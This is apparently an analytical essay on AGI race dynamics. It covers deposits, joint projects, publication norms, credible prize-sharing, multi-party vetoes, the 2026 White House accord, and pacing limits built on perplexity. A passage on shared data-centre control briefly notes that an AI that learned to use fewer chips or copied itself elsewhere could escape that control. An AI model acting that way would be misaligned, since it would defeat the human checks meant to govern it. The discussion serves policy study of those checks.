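The paper's text describes a version that requires a smaller deposit than its formula does. A developer forfeits the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. Because an uncertified developer is certain to lose the money, a deposit of 40 is enough to reach 62.5. The custodian can also collect before a catastrophe, while there is still somebody to collect from. But a state that valued AGI at 1,000 would deploy under either version and accept the loss of the deposit. An equal split would remove its reason to go first however much it valued AGI.

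### Joint projects

If two states split the cost as well as the prize, each would receive half of the combined result, whichever of them deployed AGI. Each would then want to wait until AGI was worth 62.5. A joint project has this effect if the partners actually share the costs and control.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a careful, value-aligned project came close to AGI first, the company would stop competing with it and start helping it. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that governments could set up a project for existing efforts to join, or that developers could agree to limit how much capabilities grow each year. They thought that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime. A joint project narrows the gap between coming first and coming second for every partner, while a limit on growth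 only slows development.

Merging teams also reduces the number of competitors, and the most important mergers are between teams that fear each other's victory. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues with no information, μ = 1 and enmity e = 0.5, going from five teams to two cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to zero. But a merger of American labs might frighten China, and if that raised enmity between the two remaining teams to 1, the risk would be 50%, not much lower than before the merger.

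Partners also have to agree on who directs the project, which OpenAI's founders failed to do with Musk. A partner that leaves takes its knowledge with it, so the split would start a race between nearly equal teams, which is the most dangerous kind in most of the simple models.

### Publishing everything, or slowing alone

Gan finds that immediate publication could slow the labs without dividing the prize. In the ideal case, all three labs publish each finding about AI capabilities as soon as they make it, so they all build on the same knowledge and none can improve its chance of winning by working faster. Each lab's research also brings every lab closer to the finish and adds to everyone's danger in the same proportion, so a lab no longer gets the full benefit of its speed while counting only a third of the harm. The labs choose the same pace as under the common rule, with a 6% chance of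 catastrophe.

That result depends on labs publishing all their findings immediately. In the model, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by about 1.08. If labs could keep findings private for three months, a lab that used the whole period could raise its chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 39%. Someone who expects small leads to become decisive would be much more tempted to withhold findings. If each month of lead nearly tripled the odds, the same three months would raise the chance to 91%.

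Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, which could use the findings without publishing their own. The model's catastrophe is an AI failure or loss of control, so the calculation doesn't cover criminals or terrorists who might misuse what the labs publish. A lab that fears permanent rule by a particular rival will be very reluctant to share its best work with that rival. Sharing findings only among American labs would ease this fear but would require strong protection against spies.

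A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than if all labs slowed down together. If one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the rule.

Under Gan's formulas, the restrained lab finishes after 69 months and its rivals after about 20, so its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 1%. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25% to 43%, but its expected payoff still falls by roughly a fifth. If the labs had agreed to split the prize equally, the same slowdown would raise its expected payoff by about half, assuming the other labs' speeds stayed the same.

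Rivals may speed up when one lab holds back a little. With three labs, the other two slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With five labs, the prize must be worth more than 15 times that business. When the prize is that large, a rival whose chance of winning has just risen has less to gain from going faster, relative to what it already expects to get.

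### Why would a winner keep its promise?

A winner powerful enough to determine the future can also refuse to share its gains. Bova and colleagues note that enormous profits might give a company the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They also find that companies rarely want to leave a windfall clause after learning who is ahead, and treat this as evidence that the pledge is credible, but the finding only covers the period before anyone has won. In the example with a 68% pledge, the leader expects 0.80 if it stays in the clause and 0.40 if it returns to the dangerous race. Once it has won safely, it no longer faces that race and can get 1 by keeping everything, so a selfish leader would stay in the clause until it won and then break its promise.

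Rivals can foresee this. In the preemption model, a promised 40% share keeps both states waiting until AGI is worth 62.5, but only if they trust each other completely. The next table shows how this threshold changes with the chance that the winner pays, assuming that both states agree on that chance and that a winner that breaks its promise pays nothing.

| Chance that the winner pays | Expected share for the follower | Value at which states rush to deploy |
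|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 62.5 |
| 75% | 30% | 31.3 |
| 50% | 20% | 20.8 |
| 10% | 4% | 13.6 |
| 0% | 0% | 12.5 |

A 25% chance that the winner breaks its promise to share the prize halves the threshold. People who expect the strongest lock-in have the least reason to trust such promises, since nobody could force an unopposed winner to pay. Prize-sharing is more likely to work where the winner would be very rich but still subject to courts, other states or its own government. A winner with modest goals might also pay willingly, because a small part of its wealth would satisfy everyone else.

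Developers can make a promise safer by carrying out part of it before the race ends. Competing companies could exchange shares now, for example, so that each would own part of the winner. Courts could enforce that ownership as long as the winner remained under a government. States have no such court, and what they own today may be small compared with the prize. In the earlier example of a preventive war, the weaker country expected 30 units from fighting, but only 10 of the 100 at stake existed before superintelligence, so no advance payment could have satisfied it. It would have needed some lasting control over the system that produced the other 90.

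Shared control of computing power could give the winner a reason to keep sharing with the other country. The two might agree to run their most powerful systems only in data centres that either could switch off, so that a winner that stopped sharing would lose the use of its machines. This threat works only while the winner cannot replace them. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a country that lost half of its machines could regain its previous total in six months. The agreement would therefore have to cover new chips too. A system that learned to work with far fewer chips, or copied itself elsewhere, could escape this control.

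The countries might instead build the promise into the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI systems that two countries build together to enforce a treaty. Neither country would then have to trust the other's future leaders, but both would have to be sure of what the AI would do once it was more capable than its inspectors. Reliable methods for checking an AI's goals may not exist before one country wins, which is when they would be needed.

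Verification helps detect broken promises, but it can also reveal that a rival is about to deploy, which can start a final sprint. The preemption paper therefore recommends combining inspection with prize-sharing. If the follower is sure to receive 40% of the prize, news of the rival's progress gives it no reason to deploy below 62.5.

Competition also limits what inspectors can reveal. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying the material could help other developers. Rivals therefore cannot check that evidence and must rely on METR's judgement. A guaranteed share of the prize would give companies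 less reason to withhold it.

Giving several parties a veto makes a promise harder to break if they are independent. Suppose that five officials must all approve any change in who controls a powerful AI, and each would approve an illegitimate change 30% of the time. An illegitimate change would then succeed only 0.2% of the time. But if each official approves a legitimate change 95% of the time, all five approve it only 77% of the time. Requiring four of the five raises that to 98%, but illegitimate changes then succeed 3% of the time.

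Constitutional limits are meant to create vetoes of this kind within a country. A law might require a court, the legislature and the company that runs the data centres to agree before anyone could change the AI's chain of command. The calculation above fails if one president can dismiss or threaten all of them. It also fails if the AI can do the work without them, so the veto holders must control something the system needs, such as electricity or the keys that authorise its actions. Vetoes held only by the winner's citizens offer a foreign rival limited reassurance, because they may stop a dictator at home and still allow a democratic majority to dominate everyone else.

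### The 2026 accord and the pacing proposals

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026, does not change the prize or the speed of the race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and it has no penalties. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and appoint independent directors to oversee the results.

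Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work. Gan tests a much larger increase than the accord requires, in which every lab raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%. The labs respond by putting 75% into capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety work and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. The White House is considering binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Gan points out that a law requiring the four measures would still let each lab choose its own speed.

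Many people inside the companies want the option of going slower. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" in July. They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Such tools would make it more practical to limit the pace of development, though the statement does not set a limit.

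In OpenAI's November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman go further and argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Pachocki suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each lab would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough.

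This proposal is mainly meant to slow development, but it might also make the prize smaller. If developers had to wait a year at each limit, a follower seven months behind would catch up before the leader could move on, so no one could build a lead of several years. Altman and Brockman think competition protects against concentrated power, and several developers at the same limit could provide that competition. But each lab would know that its rivals were level with it, and a lab that secretly went past the limit could gain the whole prize. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to go slowly fails because each lab gains by breaking it.

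Anthropic's December response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), concerns how to measure a limit. Kaplan published the company's figures for pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity, and offered to work on shared measures. But he warned that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A lab could keep to a limit on loss and still make its models more capable by doing more reinforcement learning. The response doesn't change the prize for coming first, and it would affect how fast labs move only if they used better measures to enforce a real limit.

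OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted some disadvantage by publishing internal figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds data on how the company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research AI does, and how well people oversee its agents. Regulators would need the figures on computing power to enforce Gan's common rule, which limits the share that goes to capability research. If inspectors can confirm those figures at every leading lab, each lab will have less reason to suspect that the others are cheating. But none of these proposals guarantees the losers any part of what the winner gains, and limiting the pace of American companies alone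 would not reassure a lab that expects China to win while it waits.
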